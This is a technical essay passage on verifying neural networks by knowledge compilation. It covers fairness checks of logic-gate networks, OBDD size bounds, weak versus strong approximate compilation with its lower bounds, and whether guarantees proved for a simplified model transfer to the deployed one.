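*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checks fairness and robustness over the whole input space. Fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same label if the network's confidence for one of them exceeds a threshold κ. Confidence is the winning class's share of the ones in the output. The encoding contains two copies of the network, and a satisfiability solver searches for a pair of people that breaks the rule. Repeating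 the search for different values of κ gives the lowest threshold at which the network is fair, to within 0.05.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each and predicted outcomes such as income or credit risk from 7 to 16 features. Kresse and colleagues describe their predictive performance as competitive. With a limit of eight hours, they determined the fairness threshold for all networks except the ones for the German Credit dataset that had more than 100 gates per layer. Every query for one of the networks with 300 gates per layer took less than 10 seconds.

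These experiments tested only satisfiability, so they show whether some pair of people is treated differently but not how many pairs are. A count would also have to exclude inputs that cannot describe anyone. Kresse and colleagues encode a number as bits, each indicating whether the number exceeds a certain threshold, so a feature with 20 such bits has only 21 valid patterns out of about a million.

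Logic-gate networks are not easy to compile either. The guarantee for constraint languages does not cover ten of the 16 gates. With three layers, each output bit depends on at most 2³ = 8 input bits, so the circuit for one bit is tiny. But deciding between two classes means comparing the number of ones in two blocks of output bits, which is a vote of up to 300 small trees. Random forests pose the same difficulty, and random wiring probably makes it worse, since sparse random graphs are usually expanders.

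The wiring is fixed before training, so a developer could choose wiring that compiles small. Suppose each output bit depends only on eight consecutive inputs. An OBDD that reads the inputs in order then has to store only the last seven inputs and the running score, which has at most 301 values for 300 output bits. It therefore needs at most 128 × 301 = 38,528 nodes per input, or fewer than four million for 100 inputs, whatever gates the training selects. This approach suits sequences better than images. A 3 × 3 patch in an image 28 pixels wide spans 59 pixels when read row by row, so the OBDD might have to store 58 of them. Experiments would be needed to measure how much accuracy is lost by restricting the wiring this way.

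### Circuits that may be wrong on some inputs

In approximate compilation, the circuit can differ from the model on a limited share of inputs. de Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, distinguish two versions. Let f be the function to compile and g the function that the circuit computes, and let x be a random input. The circuit is a weak ε-approximation if

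Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε,

and a strong ε-approximation if

Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε · Pr[f(x) = 1].

Weak approximation is nearly useless for rare violations. Suppose f is 1 only on the inputs that violate a safety property, and these are 0.1% of all inputs. With an error allowance of ε = 1%, the constant 0 is a valid circuit because it is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, yet it misses every violation.

The same problem affects encodings with a variable for each neuron. A network with n inputs and ten neurons has 2ⁿ runs among 2ⁿ⁺¹⁰ assignments, or fewer than one in a thousand. The constant 0 is therefore a weak 0.1%-approximation of the constraint system for every network with ten or more neurons. The distribution of x also matters. If x is uniform over all black-and-white images of 256 pixels, a circuit could meet the error bound and still be wrong on every recognizable digit.

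Strong approximation measures the error relative to the number of violations. With a violation rate of 0.1% and ε = 1%, the circuit can be wrong on at most 0.001% of inputs, so its count is within 1% of the true count. Under the uniform distribution, the circuit also gives the correct answer to the satisfiability query for any ε below 1, because it can't miss every violation or report one when there are none.

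The guarantee still covers only the set of violations as a whole, not every subset. Suppose 1% of violations occur when a certain sensor has failed. The circuit may omit all of these, and a later query with the sensor fixed to "failed" would return no violations. Approximating the model instead of the set of violations is even riskier, since an error that is small relative to everything the model accepts can be large relative to the few inputs that break a rule.

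De Colnet and Mengel proved that, for every ε below 1/2, some functions of n variables require a d-DNNF of size 2^Ω(n) even for weak ε-approximation. For strong ε-approximation, the same bound holds for every ε below 1, even for some functions that the constant 0 weakly approximates. Their hard examples are systems of n/100 parity constraints over n variables. The proof again covers the solutions with rectangles, but now a rectangle may contain wrong assignments. Within each rectangle, they consider the largest subrectangle that contains only solutions, and show that every solution outside it comes with at least one wrong assignment, so allowing errors does not help.

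The resulting bound is about 2^(n/100)/4 gates for small ε, which is 256 for 1,000 variables and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 10,000. The argument needs the rectangles to be disjoint, which determinism ensures. The paper leaves open whether a similar bound holds for DNNFs, which are enough for satisfiability queries.

Approximation helps for single neurons. De Colnet and Mengel cite a result that every threshold function with non-negative weights has a strong ε-approximation by an OBDD of size polynomial in n and 1/ε, although some threshold functions need exponentially large exact OBDDs. Combining these diagrams into a network is harder. A second-layer neuron receives only the patterns that the first layer produces, and its diagram could be wrong on those patterns while being right on almost all others. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can produce strong approximations for all multilayer networks,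 since it would also decide satisfiability. De Colnet and Mengel name neural networks as a promising setting for approximate compilation because learned models are inexact anyway. That reason is weak for safety checks, which are meant to find the deployed model's errors.

### Whether the guarantee carries over

A circuit for a simplified model is exact for that model, so the simplest way to keep the guarantee is to deploy the simplified model. For Shi and colleagues, this would mean using the two-digit weights in the deployed neurons as well as in the diagram. Test accuracy would then reflect the full loss in accuracy from the simplification.

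If the original model stays in use, a proof about the simplified model gives a weaker guarantee. If the two models disagree on a share d of inputs, the original's violation rate is at most the simplified model's rate plus d. So even if the circuit proves that the simplified model never violates the property, the original may violate it on up to a share d of inputs. Similar accuracy does not guarantee that d is small. The one-digit and two-digit neurons differ by 0.8 points in accuracy, so on average they disagree on at least 0.8% of test images, and nothing limits their disagreement on other images.

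One can estimate d by running both models on random inputs. Three million runs without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that d is below about one in a million. But three million runs of the original model without a violation would give the same bound on its violation rate, without a simplified model or a circuit. Simplifying and compiling the model is therefore worthwhile only if there are many properties to check, because a single bound on d applies to all of them.

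An approximation with errors in only one direction avoids this problem. If the circuit accepts every violating input, and perhaps some safe ones, then the original model is safe whenever the circuit has no solutions. Neither of de Colnet and Mengel's definitions requires the errors to be one-sided. Proving that a given circuit accepts every violating input is again a satisfiability query on the original network.

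For some properties, a developer can instead run the original model alongside the compiled one. Suppose the compiled model provably never accelerates at a stop sign. If the car accelerates only when both models output "accelerate", the car has the same guarantee, and the original model still makes all other decisions. The car will sometimes fail to accelerate when it should, so this method is acceptable only where holding back is safe.
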